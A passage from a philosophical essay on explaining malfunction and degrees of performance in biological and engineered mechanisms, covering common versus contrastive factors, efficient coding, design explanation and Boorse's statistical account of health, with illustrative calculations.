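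| Neither | The windscreen wipers | Nothing changes in the smoke or the running |

(They say that the carburettor produces the sparks, but it mixes air and fuel. The spark plugs produce the sparks.)

They call the oil leak a contrastive factor and the sparks a common factor. Their main claim is that an explanation of a malfunction should include common factors as well as contrastive ones. They think other philosophers of mechanisms have missed this by assuming that a part either performs its role and helps the system work, or fails and helps it malfunction. The spark plugs perform their role perfectly but contribute to the smoke, as the kidneys do to heart failure, so even a component that is 100% effective can help explain why the whole system performs badly.

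Van Eck and Gervais also find Lipton's question a little awkward. The natural alternative to thick black smoke is a normal amount of smoke, and the natural alternative to running normally is running roughly or not at all. Comparing amounts of smoke makes it easier to see what the common factors do. If oil is dripping onto a hot exhaust, the leak is the fault, but the exhaust's temperature affects how much of the oil burns.

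Van Eck and Gervais hold that common factors exist when a capacity is impaired but not when it is absent. A person may see badly because something is wrong with their visual cortex, the part of the brain that first processes signals from the eyes. Their retina still affects what they see, just as it does in someone with normal sight. But van Eck and Gervais think it makes no sense for one factor to contribute both to a capacity's presence and to its absence.

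A simple formula shows why this is often right. Suppose that *y* = *ab*, where *y* is the performance of the whole system, and *a* and *b* measure how well two parts in a chain work, from 0 to 1. If *b* is impaired, at 0.5, lowering *a* from 1 to 0.8 lowers *y* from 0.5 to 0.4. But if *b* is 0, *y* is 0 whatever *a* is. When a person's optic nerves are cut, the state of the retina no longer affects sight, so it matters only to normal function.

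There are exceptions, such as a stiff electric motor that might not turn at its usual voltage but would at a higher one. The voltage would then affect both how fast a healthy motor turns and whether the stiff one turns at all. It would be more accurate to call a factor common if changing it would change the output of both the faulty system and the healthy one.

Van Eck and Gervais limit their analysis to systems in which one can trace a fault to a particular place. They contrast such faults with cystic fibrosis, where a mutation in one gene affects all the components downstream of it. A doctor would therefore find far fewer healthy parts to treat as common factors.

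### Sleep disorders

Their main example is a group of sleep disorders that involve circadian rhythms, the roughly 24-hour cycles that the body generates itself. They divide the mechanism for sleeping and waking into three capacities: receiving cues about the time of day, keeping time, and signaling the time to the systems that produce sleep.

Light is the most important cue. Signals travel from the retina along a nerve pathway called the retinohypothalamic tract to the suprachiasmatic nucleus, a small region of the brain that works as a clock. Its cells fire quickly by day and slowly by night, and other regions use this rhythm to regulate sleep. The clock also controls the release of the hormone melatonin at night, which in turn acts on the clock.

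Without outside cues the clock runs slightly slow, so light has to reset it every day. Suppose a person's clock has a 24.2-hour cycle and receives no light signals. The person gets sleepy 12 minutes later each day, and after 60 days wants to sleep at noon instead of midnight. Some totally blind people have a disorder like this. They cannot reset the clock by light, but their ability to sleep in a regular cycle is only impaired. Whether something has failed or weakened thus depends on which capacity one describes.

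One of Van Eck and Gervais's three reasons for separating contrastive factors from common ones is that it helps with repair. They say that a doctor should intervene on the damaged pathway and not on the clock, since normal sleep also needs the clock. This is sensible advice for an oil leak but too strict for medicine. Doctors cannot repair the fault in blind patients, so they can treat a common factor instead. They give melatonin at the same time each day, which acts on the clock and can keep it in step with day and night. The distinction is still useful to doctors, because the treatment depends on the patient having a working clock to adjust.

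Another reason is that finding a fault depends on knowing the normal mechanism. If a patient's retina responds to light and their body keeps a regular 24.2-hour cycle, the retina and the clock both seem to work, so the fault is probably in the pathway between them. Someone who did not know about the pathway would not think to look there.

Their third reason is understanding. They draw on the philosopher James Woodward's idea that an explanation should let people work out what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who knows only about the damaged pathway can explain why the patient's sleep drifts and ask what would happen if the damage were less severe. Someone who also knows about the healthy clock can work out how fast the sleep will drift, because the speed depends on the length of the clock's cycle. With a cycle of 24.5 hours instead of 24.2, the patient would want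 to sleep at noon after only 24 days.

Their list of disorders also includes one that affects shift workers. A night worker's pathway and clock may both be healthy, while their working hours conflict with daylight. On Garson's account, nothing is broken, because the problem is not internal. A contrast can still explain why the worker sleeps worse during weeks of night shifts than during weeks of day shifts, but it doesn't show whether this poor performance is a malfunction.

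### Whether something happens and how much

Philosophers disagree about whether explanations should include causes that affect only how something happens. Strevens excludes them, while Craver's conditionals let them in.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes how Strevens decides what to leave out of an explanation. He starts with a description of the causes detailed enough to guarantee the event, then removes each detail or makes it less specific, as long as the description still guarantees the event. An explanation of why a window shattered, for example, can omit anything that affected only the shape of the pieces.

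Craver thinks an explanation should also cover what triggers, inhibits and modulates a phenomenon. One of his examples is the ion channels in a nerve cell's membrane, which let charged particles through. A channel's size affects how many particles can pass, and so how much the cell's voltage changes. Two channels can have the same function but differ in size, so a graded explanation needs to include factors like size.

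Strevens could reply that the degree itself is what needs explaining. The heart that beats 50 times a minute and moves 60 millilitres per beat pumps 3 litres a minute. To explain why the flow is below 4 litres, one can loosen the figures to any rate up to 50 and any amount below 80 millilitres, because these would guarantee it. To explain why the flow is 3 litres, one has to keep figures that multiply to 3 litres, so both the rate and the amount per beat stay in the explanation.

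This reply works only if the phenomenon is neither too coarse nor too fine. If the phenomenon is a flow of exactly 3.000 litres, a deep breath that changes the flow by a millilitre becomes part of the explanation. A range such as 2.9 to 3.1 litres would exclude the breath, but someone has to choose the range. Each value also needs its own explanation, whereas a graded account should show how the flow changes with heart rate. Strevens could treat that relationship as the phenomenon, since he allows explanations of regularities.

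Even then, his method only identifies which causes belong in the explanation. Both the rate and the amount per beat belong, but one would still have to calculate how much restoring each would gain (0.6 litres for the rate and 0.5 for the amount). Craver's conditionals have the same limitation. With either approach, a graded explanation has to include causes that change how much happens and state how much they change it.

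Strevens also does not allow very different causes to be merged into one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One cannot explain a broken window by saying that either a rock or a sonic boom broke it. Similarly, one presumably cannot explain low blood flow by saying that the heart has either a leaking valve or a weak muscle. The two faults may reduce the flow by the same amount, but they need different treatments.

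Van Eck and Gervais side with Craver in accepting both kinds of cause, but they link contrastive factors to whether something occurs and common factors to how it occurs. This division does not fit cases of degree. Partial damage to the light pathway is a contrastive factor, but it may only weaken the resetting of the clock. And although the clock is a common factor, destroying it would abolish the rhythm.

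Levy and Bechtel take a different approach in *Abstraction and the organization of mechanisms* (2013), arguing that one can sometimes explain a mechanism's behaviour from its pattern of connections, without describing what its parts are made of. Their example is a network motif, a small pattern of connections that recurs in biological networks. In this motif, protein X switches on the production of protein Y, and both must be present to switch on gene Z. A brief signal that activates X has no effect on Z, because Y doesn't have time to build up. This explanation is the same whatever the proteins are.

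How long a signal must last also depends on quantities that the pattern leaves out. Suppose that Y breaks down at a rate α, and that Z needs half of Y's maximum level. In a standard model, the delay is (ln 2)/α, which is about 7 minutes if α is 0.1 per minute and about 14 minutes if α is 0.05 per minute. A 10-minute signal would switch on Z in the first case but not in the second. Explaining this difference requires knowing α, but not the shape or chemistry of Y. A graded explanation can therefore leave out a great deal about its components, but it must include the quantities that affect performance.

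The two sides may be closer than they appear. Craver asks for all the relevant details, not every detail. According to *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016), even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation involves many kinds of abstraction. The two sides differ more clearly over cases such as the Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this model includes the opening and closing of channels but not the molecular mechanism behind it. Craver calls it a mere sketch of a mechanism, while his critics say that leaving out detail can sometimes improve an explanation. The model's equations can give the size of an impulse under different conditions. That may be enough for some comparisons, but not for explaining why a mutation makes a channel open more slowly.

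### Detail where the fault is

Engineers often have to explain why a product does not work, and they must decide how much detail to include. Van Eck (2015), in *Mechanistic explanation in engineering science*, argues that engineers describe functions in two ways, depending on what they want to explain.

A behaviour function is a full account of what goes into a device and what comes out, in keeping with physical laws such as the conservation of energy. An electric screwdriver takes in electricity and screws, and gives out turning force, heat, noise and the same screws. An effect function includes only the result that people want, such as tightening screws. One can work out the effect from the behaviour but not the other way round, because devices that behave differently can have the same effect. Petrol and electric cars both accelerate, for example, but convert energy differently. An effect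 function is enough for measuring effectiveness, but measuring energy efficiency also requires knowing how much electricity goes in.

Engineers who diagnose faults often use effect functions. Van Eck describes a method called Functional Interpretation Language, which Bell, Snooke and Price published in 2007. It represents a car's brake light by a trigger (someone presses the pedal), an effect (the red lamps light up) and a purpose (to warn the driver behind). If someone presses the pedal and the lamps stay dark, the engineer might check the lamp circuit or the pedal switch. If the lamps are on when nobody is pressing the pedal, the switch is the more likely cause.

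Van Eck thinks such a description explains, in a coarse way, how a faulty car differs from a normal one. That seems generous, because a driver who asks why the brake lights are off already knows that they should come on when she presses the pedal. The description is more useful for deciding where to look for the cause.

Once engineers find the fault, they need more detail about it. Van Eck calls the ideal "local specificity and global abstraction". If a ring on an electric hob stays cold because of a broken wire, the explanation should describe the break, including the physical damage to the wire. For the rest of the hob, it is enough to say what each part does. (If the device has a backup system, one also has to explain why the backup failed.)

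This ideal suits complete failures better than partial ones. If a brake light shines at half its usual brightness, an engineer who records only whether it is lit might miss the fault. In a note to *Mechanistic explanation in engineering science*, van Eck distinguishes asking why a device shows a behaviour with one value rather than another from asking why the behaviour does not occur at all. A graded explanation has to answer the first question, but he does not develop that question as part of his account of malfunction.

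Van Eck's account of reverse engineering comes closer. Engineers take a product apart, remove its components one at a time and observe what changes. They then describe each component by its behaviour function to find the ones that perform poorly. His example is an electric wok that heated its bowl unevenly because its heating elements were in too narrow a channel. The engineers redesigned the wok with a thicker bowl of a different shape. No part had broken, but the wok fell short of what they wanted. To see why, they needed structural details that a statement of effect, such as "heats the bowl", would have left out.

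Van Eck applies his ideal to a biological example, thrombosis, in which a clot obstructs a blood vessel. He says the explanation should describe the damage to the vessel, because a slightly damaged vessel may still carry blood. But how much blood gets through also depends on parts away from the damage. When fluid flows smoothly through a simple tube at a fixed pressure difference, the flow rate is proportional to the fourth power of the radius, so narrowing the tube by 10% reduces the flow to 0.9⁴, or about 66% of normal. Raising the pressure difference by about 52% would restore normal flow.

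Explaining the amount of flow therefore requires knowing the pressure the heart maintains, but not the shape of the heart muscle. The natural way to extend van Eck's ideal to partial failures is to describe the faulty part's structure in detail and give figures for any other part that affects the result.

### From performance to mechanism

Lipton modelled his account on John Stuart Mill's method for discovering causes, which compares two cases that are alike in every relevant respect but one. Comparisons of performance can likewise help researchers discover an unknown mechanism. If two systems perform a task similarly well, or get worse under the same conditions, this is some evidence that they work in similar ways. This is called performance-similarity reasoning, and it is common in cognitive science, where researchers compare people with computer models.

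The reasoning is an inference to the best explanation. Researchers observe a pattern of performance in people and show that a certain type of mechanism would produce it. If no rival mechanism explains the pattern as well, they conclude that people probably have a mechanism of that type. If a proposed mechanism would produce a different pattern, that counts against it.

The speed at which a system performs a task can rule out some explanations of how it does so. In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that nerve cells take a few milliseconds to respond, yet people can recognise things in a few hundred milliseconds. That leaves time for only about 100 steps in a row. On a fast computer, a program that needs a million steps in a row might recognise faces as accurately as people do, but the brain could not run it in time. Feldman and Ballard concluded that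 the brain must do much of the work in parallel.

Researchers can also compare how two systems perform after an intervention, such as damage. Some people with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise familiar faces, still learn the correct names for those faces faster than incorrect ones. One possible explanation is that their ability to recognise faces is intact but cut off from consciousness. In 1993, the psychologists Martha Farah, Randall O'Reilly and Shaun Vecera used a small artificial neural network to test whether damage to face recognition itself could produce the same pattern. They trained the network to associate faces with names and other information, then removed some of the units that processed faces. The network became poor at naming the faces, but it relearned the correct names faster than it learned incorrect ones.

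The experiment suggests that a single weakened mechanism could produce the pattern seen in patients, so we need not assume a separate mechanism for conscious recognition. It does not prove that patients' brains work this way, because damage to a different mechanism might produce the same pattern.

Comparing systems under intervention usually gives stronger evidence than comparing their normal performance, because systems that work differently may perform alike until something disturbs them. A heart and a mechanical pump might both move 5 litres a minute, for example, but adrenaline would speed up only the heart.

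## Explaining why one component works better or at less cost

An engineer can choose between two pumps if she knows which one uses less power, but to build a third that is better than both, she needs to know why it uses less. Biologists ask the same kind of question about organs that nobody designed, such as why gills work better than lungs in water.

### What "functions better" means

Philosophers of technology have mostly studied when people are justified in saying an artefact has a certain function. In *Function Ascription and Explanation*, Van Eck and Weber (2014) ask what such a statement helps to explain. They consider why people produced an artefact, why it fails to do what they expect, and how it works. They also consider redesign, where engineers want to say that one component functions better than another.

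Van Eck and Weber discuss an electric wok in which a halogen lamp could replace the heating coil. Both parts convert electricity into radiation, which heats the bowl. Van Eck and Weber argue that engineers cannot rank the two parts from a description of this behaviour, so they have to talk about how well each part performs its function.

However, a description of behaviour can include amounts. Suppose the coil turns 60% of its electricity into radiation and the lamp 85%. These figures distinguish the parts without mentioning a function, but they don't show which part is better. In a hotplate that heats a pan by touching it, radiation that escapes into the room is a loss, so the coil might be the better choice. Someone who says that the lamp functions better is comparing the two amounts and also judging that the part ought to produce more radiation. Van Eck and Weber call such statements normative.

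As with the pumps, "better" could mean more effective or more efficient. A lamp that wastes less electricity than the coil might still give the bowl too little radiation. Another reason to prefer the lamp, which Van Eck and Weber mention, is that it might produce less heat or noise as a by-product.

The lamp's greater efficiency can explain why the new wok uses less electricity, or why the engineers chose the lamp. But to explain why the lamp is more efficient, one has to know that its filament is much hotter than the coil. As an object gets hotter, the power it radiates rises much faster than the heat it loses to the surrounding air, so a larger share of its energy leaves as radiation.

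Replacing a component with a better one may not improve the wok. For example, polished metal reflects most of the radiation that reaches it, so a lamp might heat a shiny bowl poorly. Van Eck and Weber therefore say engineers need to know how the old component is connected to the others before they replace it.

### Plans and goals

The ICE theory of technical functions gives one answer to why radiation counts as the effect that matters in a wok. The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed the theory, and van Eck and Weber use it. ICE stands for the three kinds of theory it combines: intentional theories, which are based on what designers want; causal-role theories, such as Cummins's; and evolutionist theories, which are based on a thing's history.

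The theory starts from a use plan, the series of actions by which someone uses a thing to reach a goal. The plan for a wok might be to switch it on, wait for the bowl to heat up and stir-fry some vegetables. A person is justified in ascribing a capacity to a part as its function, relative to this plan, under the following conditions:

- I: she believes that the part has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of it;
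- C: she can justify these beliefs, for example from experience or scientific knowledge;
- E: she has told others about the plan and vouched for these beliefs, or has learned of both from someone else.

The lamp's radiation qualifies because it helps to cook the vegetables. The lamp also lights the kitchen, but the plan doesn't depend on that, so a brighter glow would not make it a better part. Like Cummins's definition, this one requires only that the part have the capacity. But the goal gives engineers a reason to rank parts, because one lamp may fry the vegetables while a weaker one leaves them soggy.

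Van Eck and Weber use the theory to examine why anyone produced the computer mouse. Their preferred answer cites the goals of its designer, Douglas Engelbart, his use plan and the people he told about it, because without these the mouse would not have gone into production. They prefer this to saying that Engelbart justifiably ascribed to the mouse the function of indicating positions on a screen. The two answers seem closer than they suggest, since on the ICE theory ascribing a function largely means having such beliefs and passing them on.

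They also concede to a reviewer that a designer can begin production on an unjustified belief. For example, if she wrongly thinks that a lamp is more efficient than a coil, she will still put it in the wok. Her belief then explains why the lamp is there, even though the lamp wastes electricity.

### From structure to performance

De Ridder (2006), in *Mechanistic artefact explanation*, describes two ways to explain how an artefact works. The top-down way divides its overall behaviour into simpler behaviours and identifies the parts responsible for them. The bottom-up way starts with the materials and shapes of the parts and shows how these give the parts their capacities.

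He finds both kinds of description in Thomas Edison's patent for the phonograph. Edison describes the mouthpiece from the top down, saying that it can be of any kind as long as it has openings that strengthen hissing consonants. He describes the cylinder from the bottom up, including its spiral groove, the foil wrapped around it and the threaded shaft that moves it sideways as it turns. When someone speaks, a vibrating point presses the pattern of the sound into the foil.

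As de Ridder points out, an artefact's parts need not match its behaviours one to one, since several parts may share one behaviour and one part may have several. To play back a recording, for example, a phonograph needs a point that follows the groove, a spring that holds the point in place and a diaphragm that vibrates. An engineer who rates the playback as poor has graded all three parts together and doesn't yet know which to improve.

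De Ridder argues that a top-down explanation can be good without any details of the underlying structure. He calls this realization-independency, and uses it to criticise the view that more detail always makes an explanation better. His argument is convincing for the question "how does it work?", but less so for "why does this one work better?" Two phonographs may record in the same way, but one plays more quietly because the point has barely marked the foil. A top-down explanation can include the depth of the marks, but explaining why they are shallow requires knowing that the foil is too stiff.

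A paperclip has so little to divide into parts that nearly all of the explanation comes from the bottom up. De Ridder explains the clip by Hooke's law, *F* = *kx* (leaving out the direction of the force), where *F* is the clip's gripping force, *k* is its stiffness and *x* is how far its loops bend. For example, a steel clip with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre would grip with 2 newtons when a stack of paper bends it by 1 millimetre. Aluminium is about a third as stiff as steel, so an aluminium clip of the same shape would grip with about 0.7 newtons, and the papers might slip.

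The law also holds only up to the metal's elastic limit. A thick stack may bend the clip past this limit, after which it stays bent and grips less well. So the same structural facts can explain why a clip is better than its rival on 5 sheets and worse on 50.

### Advantages in biology

Biologists compare animals' organs even though animals have no use plans. The philosopher Arno Wouters distinguishes an organ's biological role from its biological advantage. Gills and lungs have the same role, taking up oxygen and getting rid of carbon dioxide. A trait has an advantage only over a stated alternative and in stated conditions. For example, gills have an advantage over lungs for an animal that gets its oxygen from water.

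Wouters uses the term "design explanation" for reasoning that shows why an organism is better off with a trait than with a stated alternative, given its other traits and its environment. (The term doesn't imply that there was a designer.) In the case of gills, the reasoning relies on Fick's law of diffusion:

*J* = *DA*(Δ*c*/Δ*x*)

Here *J* is the amount of oxygen that crosses a surface each second, *A* is the area of the surface, Δ*x* is its thickness and Δ*c* is the difference in oxygen concentration between the two sides. *D* measures how easily oxygen diffuses through the material. Other things being equal, oxygen crosses a surface four times as fast if it has twice the area and half the thickness. Gills consist of many very thin plates, which give them a large area and a small thickness.

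Air contains about 30 times as much oxygen as the same volume of water, and water is about 800 times as dense as air. If a fish and a land animal extract the same share of the oxygen, the fish has to move about 24,000 times as much mass to get the same amount. Water flows over gills in one direction, so the fish doesn't have to spend energy stopping the water and pushing it back out. Lungs would work worse in water, since they have less surface and the water would have to go in and out. On land, lungs work better than gills, because the thin plates of the gills would stick together and dry out.

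This explanation differs from an ordinary causal one. Living in water "requires" gills, meaning that a fish of a certain size and activity could not survive with lungs that took in water. But holding a dog underwater would not cause it to grow gills. Wouters concludes that a design explanation describes which combinations of traits a living thing can have, not how any animal came to have them. Some philosophers would therefore not call it an explanation. Wouters doesn't think the word matters much, and points out that the reasoning shows why gills are useful, and not just that they are.

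It also contains most of a graded mechanistic explanation. The area and thickness of the plates and the direction of the flow are features of the mechanism that determine how much oxygen the fish gets and what it expends to get it. Wouters adds a comparison with an alternative that may never have existed.

Van Eck (2015), in *Design Explanation and Idealization*, compares gulls that have white undersides with hypothetical gulls that have black ones. White is harder for a fish to see against a bright sky, so a white gull can get closer before the fish flees. The hypothetical gull otherwise resembles the real one, so the comparison isolates the effect of colour. Real changes rarely have only one effect. Dark pigment, for example, also makes feathers more resistant to wear, so a black gull might be a worse hunter but have longer-lasting feathers. The biologist therefore has to say which ability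 the comparison concerns.

### How roles and advantages fit together

The giant squid has eyes up to about 27 centimetres across, nearly three times as wide as those of any animal except the largest squid. *A Unique Advantage for Giant Eyes in Giant Squid* presents a theory of how far animals can see in the open ocean. The theory predicts that such large eyes add little for spotting mates or prey at long distances, but are unusually good for detecting very large predators. At depths below 600 metres, a giant squid could see a sperm whale more than 120 metres away.

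Van Eck and the philosopher Julie Mennes use the squid to connect advantages with role functions. One role of the eye is to detect whales, and a giant eye has the advantage of detecting them from further away than a smaller one. A biologist needs to know the role to know which performance to compare. Conversely, learning where a mechanism performs well or badly can help a biologist guess how another species performs the same role. Ichthyosaurs, extinct marine reptiles, also had enormous eyes, so they may have used them to see large predators in dim water. This is only a guess, because eyes can be large for other reasons.

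*Mechanist idealisation in systems biology* extends the approach to the organisation of a mechanism, with the example of how *E. coli* bacteria respond to heat. High temperatures make a cell's proteins lose their shape, and the cell responds by making other proteins, called chaperones, that refold them. Chaperones that have no proteins to refold attach to the molecule that switches on chaperone production, which slows that production. One can see what this feedback does by comparing the bacterium with an imaginary one that lacks it.

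Suppose the cell needs 1,000 chaperones but, without feedback, would make 1,200. In a simple model, feedback of strength *L* divides this error of 200 by 1 + *L*. If *L* is 4, the error falls to 40, so the cell makes only 1,040 chaperones and wastes less energy. The feedback is part of the mechanism's organisation, and the comparison shows how much it improves the cell's performance, though not how it evolved.

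### Efficient coding

Explanations that appeal to efficiency are most controversial in neuroscience. Nerve cells use a lot of energy and can fire only a limited number of times per second. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, nervous systems represent signals in a way that conveys as much useful information as possible within such limits. Chirimuuta (2014) argues in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* that neuroscientists who explain a computation by its efficiency are not giving a mechanistic explanation.

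Her main example is normalisation, in which a cell's response is divided by the combined activity of a group of cells. The neuroscientists Matteo Carandini and David Heeger call it a canonical neural computation, meaning a standard operation that brains use in many different places. A simple version is

*R* = 100*d*/(σ + *S*)

where *R* is a cell's firing rate, *d* is its own input, *S* is the sum of the inputs to the whole group, and σ is a constant. The 100 is the highest rate at which the cell can fire.

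Suppose the group has two cells and σ is 10. The first cell receives a weak input, and the second receives an input three times as strong. Assume that without normalisation each cell's firing rate equals its input, up to the maximum of 100.

| Scene | Inputs | Firing rates without normalisation | Firing rates with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 10 and 30 | 10 and 30 | 20 and 60 |
| Bright | 100 and 300 | 100 and 100 | 24 and 73 |

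Without normalisation, both cells reach their limit in the bright scene, so their firing rates no longer show that one input is stronger. With normalisation, the second cell fires three times as fast as the first in both scenes. But the rates then carry little information about the scene's overall brightness, so normalisation is efficient for an animal that needs to see patterns, but not for one that needs to measure the light level.

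Chirimuuta's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The same computation occurs in many neural systems.
2. Different systems can carry it out by different biophysical mechanisms.
3. The details of these mechanisms therefore do little to explain why the computation is so common.
4. Its efficiency does explain this.
5. An explanation from efficiency does not work by describing parts and their activities, so it is not mechanistic.

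She criticises a criterion called model-to-mechanism mapping, which the philosopher David Kaplan proposed in 2011. According to Kaplan, a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts, activities or features.

Chirimuuta also discusses the Gabor model of cells in the primary visual cortex. Each cell responds best to stripes of a certain width in a certain part of the visual field, and the model represents the cell's preferences as a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped curve. Kaplan regards such models as descriptions that explain nothing, but Chirimuuta replies that this one can answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

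For example, no cell's response can indicate both the position of the stripes and their spacing with perfect precision, whatever the cell is made of. Suitably measured, the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in spatial frequency (the number of stripes per degree of the visual field) must be at least 1/(4π), or about 0.08. A Gabor function comes about as close to this limit as possible. If the uncertainty in position is 0.5 degrees, the uncertainty in frequency is at least 0.16 stripes per degree. If a cell halved its uncertainty in position by responding to a smaller area, the minimum uncertainty in frequency would double to 0.32.

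The first two premises of the argument are plausible. In the fruit fly's sense of smell, cells achieve normalisation by inhibiting the nerve endings that bring in signals, while the visual cortex of mammals seems to use other means. The third premise is true only of certain questions. The inhibition explains why one cell in a fly fires 73 times a second and not 100, but a description of the fly does much less to explain why flies and monkeys both use normalisation.

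The fourth premise is the weakest. A computation's efficiency can explain why it is common only if some process favours efficient computations, as natural selection might in brains or training might in artificial neural networks. Calculating that normalisation is efficient does not rule out the possibility that it is common just because nerve cells that inhibit their neighbours are easy to grow. Chirimuuta compares efficient coding explanations with evolutionary and optimality explanations elsewhere in biology, which face the same difficulty.

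### Mechanist replies

Craver and Kaplan reply that a complete explanation of why one thing happened rather than another includes all and only the factors relevant to that contrast. The normalisation equation can leave out the chemistry of inhibition and still describe a mechanism, because it represents how the activity of many cells reduces the response of one. This reply weakens the argument that a model is non-mechanistic because it leaves out detail. But it doesn't address efficiency, which is not a component that a more detailed model would reveal.

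*Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* also rejects the conclusion that modelling mechanisms has limited explanatory value when the mechanisms are diverse. For example, barn owls and mammals both locate sounds by the difference between the times at which a sound reaches each ear. In owls, nerve fibres of different lengths delay the signals, and certain cells fire when signals from both ears arrive together. Mammals appear to use a different mechanism, in which inhibition plays a larger part. The ability has a mechanistic explanation in each group, although neither explanation applies to both.

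The philosophers William Bechtel and Oron Shagrir give efficiency a larger role. They build on the work of the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that a theory of vision should explain what the visual system computes, why it does so, and how. The "why" concerns how the computation suits the environment. For example, a visual system detects sharp changes in brightness because these often mark the edges of objects. We need this fact to understand why detecting such changes helps an animal see, and a list of nerve cells would not include it.

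On this view, Chirimuuta is right that efficiency is not a part or an activity, but wrong if she thinks the explanation is independent of the mechanism. Whether normalisation is efficient depends on how fast the cells can fire and how many resources the inhibition uses, as well as on the scenes the animal sees.

The dispute is only partly about words. Brun compares several accounts of computational explanation in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?* and concludes that many, but not all, can satisfy the same criteria as causal explanations. According to Figdor's *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Chirimuuta worries in her later work about the dangers of taking simplified models of the brain literally. This is another reason for caution, because an efficiency calculated from such a model may differ from the brain's.

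### How a part is efficient and why it is there

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how a part achieves its efficiency with why an efficient part is there.

A mechanism can answer the first question for normalisation, but the answer has to include the energy it uses. Suppose that normalisation requires an extra inhibitory cell that fires 50 times a second, and that every firing of any cell uses the same amount of energy. In the bright scene, the two original cells fire about 98 times a second between them, so the total is 148, compared with 200 without normalisation. In the dim scene, the total is 130, compared with 40. Normalisation therefore saves energy only in the bright scene. If *p* is the share of time that the animal spends in bright scenes, the average totals are 130 + 18*p* with normalisation and 40 + 160*p* without it. These are equal when *p* is about 0.63, so an animal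 that spends less than 63% of its time in bright scenes would use more energy with normalisation. The extra energy might still be worthwhile, because only the normalised cells can tell the two bright inputs apart.

These calculations don't show why any animal has the inhibitory cell, because a trait may not have evolved for its useful effects. *Potential enhanced ability of giant squid to detect sperm whales* (2013) argues, for example, that the giant squid's eyes are about the size one would expect in a squid so large. If so, its ability to see whales is probably an exaptation, meaning that the eyes didn't originally become large for that purpose, and biologists should ask why the squid's body became so big.

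This objection doesn't affect the calculation of how far the squid can see. It also depends on what the squid's eyes are compared with. A giant squid's eyes may be ordinary for a squid of its size, but they are about three times as wide as those of a similarly sized swordfish. Growing like other squid might explain why its eyes are larger than a small squid's, but not why they are larger than a swordfish's.

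Biologists can also study efficiency without taking a position on evolution. Green, Levy and Bechtel argue in *Design sans Adaptation* that optimality analysis has a role in research separate from the study of adaptation. For example, a researcher can work out the best possible design for detecting a faint signal and then compare a real cell with it. If the cell does nearly as well, the design may suggest how the cell works. If it does much worse, the researcher can look for a trade-off or limit the calculation left out.

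To explain why normalisation exists, a neuroscientist would need evidence of its history. Natural selection might have favoured animals that saw patterns better in bright light, or each brain might learn to normalise from the scenes it encounters. Inhibition also prevents the runaway activity seen in epileptic seizures, so normalisation might be a side effect of wiring that brains need anyway. The two cells in the table would fire at the same rates and use the same energy in all three cases.

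## What sets the standard for good performance

Measurements can place two hearts on a scale and show that one pumps more blood than the other, but judging that either pumps badly also requires a threshold on that scale below which performance is poor. Philosophers of biology and medicine disagree about where that threshold comes from.

One example will help to compare their answers. Suppose a 40-year-old man's heart pumps 70% of the typical volume for men his age. It moves 3.5 litres of blood a minute instead of 5 when he sits still, and 14 instead of 20 when he runs hard. Suppose also that his body needs at least 3 litres a minute to sit still and 16 to keep running at that speed. (All these figures are illustrative.) His heart then meets his body's needs at rest, but when he runs it is only 14/16, or about 88%, effective. This percentage uses the body's needs as the standard, while some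 of the accounts below use a different one.

### A quantity without a standard

Cummins's role functions identify which quantity to measure, here the heart's flow, but they give no standard by which 3.5 litres is too little. In an analysis of why the man gets breathless, the low flow would perform its role perfectly.

Craver's version includes a normal range for the heart's output, but he would need a reason for choosing that range. Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, argues that role accounts depend on what researchers find worth explaining, since otherwise almost any effect of a part could be its function. If this interest is just a state of the researcher's mind, the researcher's intuitions determine what counts as a function, when the theory should determine it. Defenders of role accounts who think the interest is something more objective have to explain what it is.

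Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, also thinks that role accounts have had trouble explaining malfunction. He adds that they could take a norm from another theory. This seems the best way to use role accounts, with the role function identifying the quantity to measure and the other theory setting the standard.

### What is typical

Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, takes the standard from statistics. He wanted to show that whether a condition is a disease is a biological fact, which doesn't depend on what people value or what doctors treat. His main proposal has four parts:

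- The reference class is a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, namely an age group of one sex of a species.
- A normal function of a part or process is a statistically typical contribution that it makes, within this class, to an individual's survival and reproduction.
- A member of the class is healthy if each internal part is ready to perform all its normal functions on typical occasions with at least typical efficiency.
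- A disease is a type of internal state that reduces one or more functional abilities below typical efficiency.

Boorse uses "efficiency" to mean how well a part serves survival and reproduction, which is closer to effectiveness than to low energy use. More activity does not always make a part more efficient. An overactive thyroid gland releases more hormone than the body needs, which is harmful, as too little would be. A long-distance runner's heart may be unusually efficient, but it is still healthy, because only a shortfall in efficiency counts as disease.

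Boorse says that only convention can settle how far below average performance must fall to count as abnormal. Suppose we use blood flow as a rough measure of the heart's efficiency, and that flow among 40-year-old men follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 litre a minute at rest and 2.5 litres a minute on a hard run. A man whose flow is 70% of average in both conditions is 1.5 standard deviations below average at rest, where about 7% of men have a lower flow, and 2.4 below on the run, where fewer than 1% do. If the lowest 2.5% count as abnormal, his flow is abnormal only on the run.

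On Boorse's account, health requires readiness, so if hard running is a typical occasion, the man's heart is diseased all the time, even while he sits. Boorse likewise says that people with haemophilia, whose blood clots poorly, have a disease even if they never get a cut.

Comparing people with other humans also explains why poor night vision is a disease only if it is poor for a human, even though cats see better in the dark than any of us. The same comparison separates disease from ordinary weakness. Boorse imagines a man who cannot lift a heavy weight. He may have normal strength, or he may be a strong man with Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands release too little hormone. He has an organ that works below the typical level only in the second case, so how much he can lift doesn't determine whether he has a disease.

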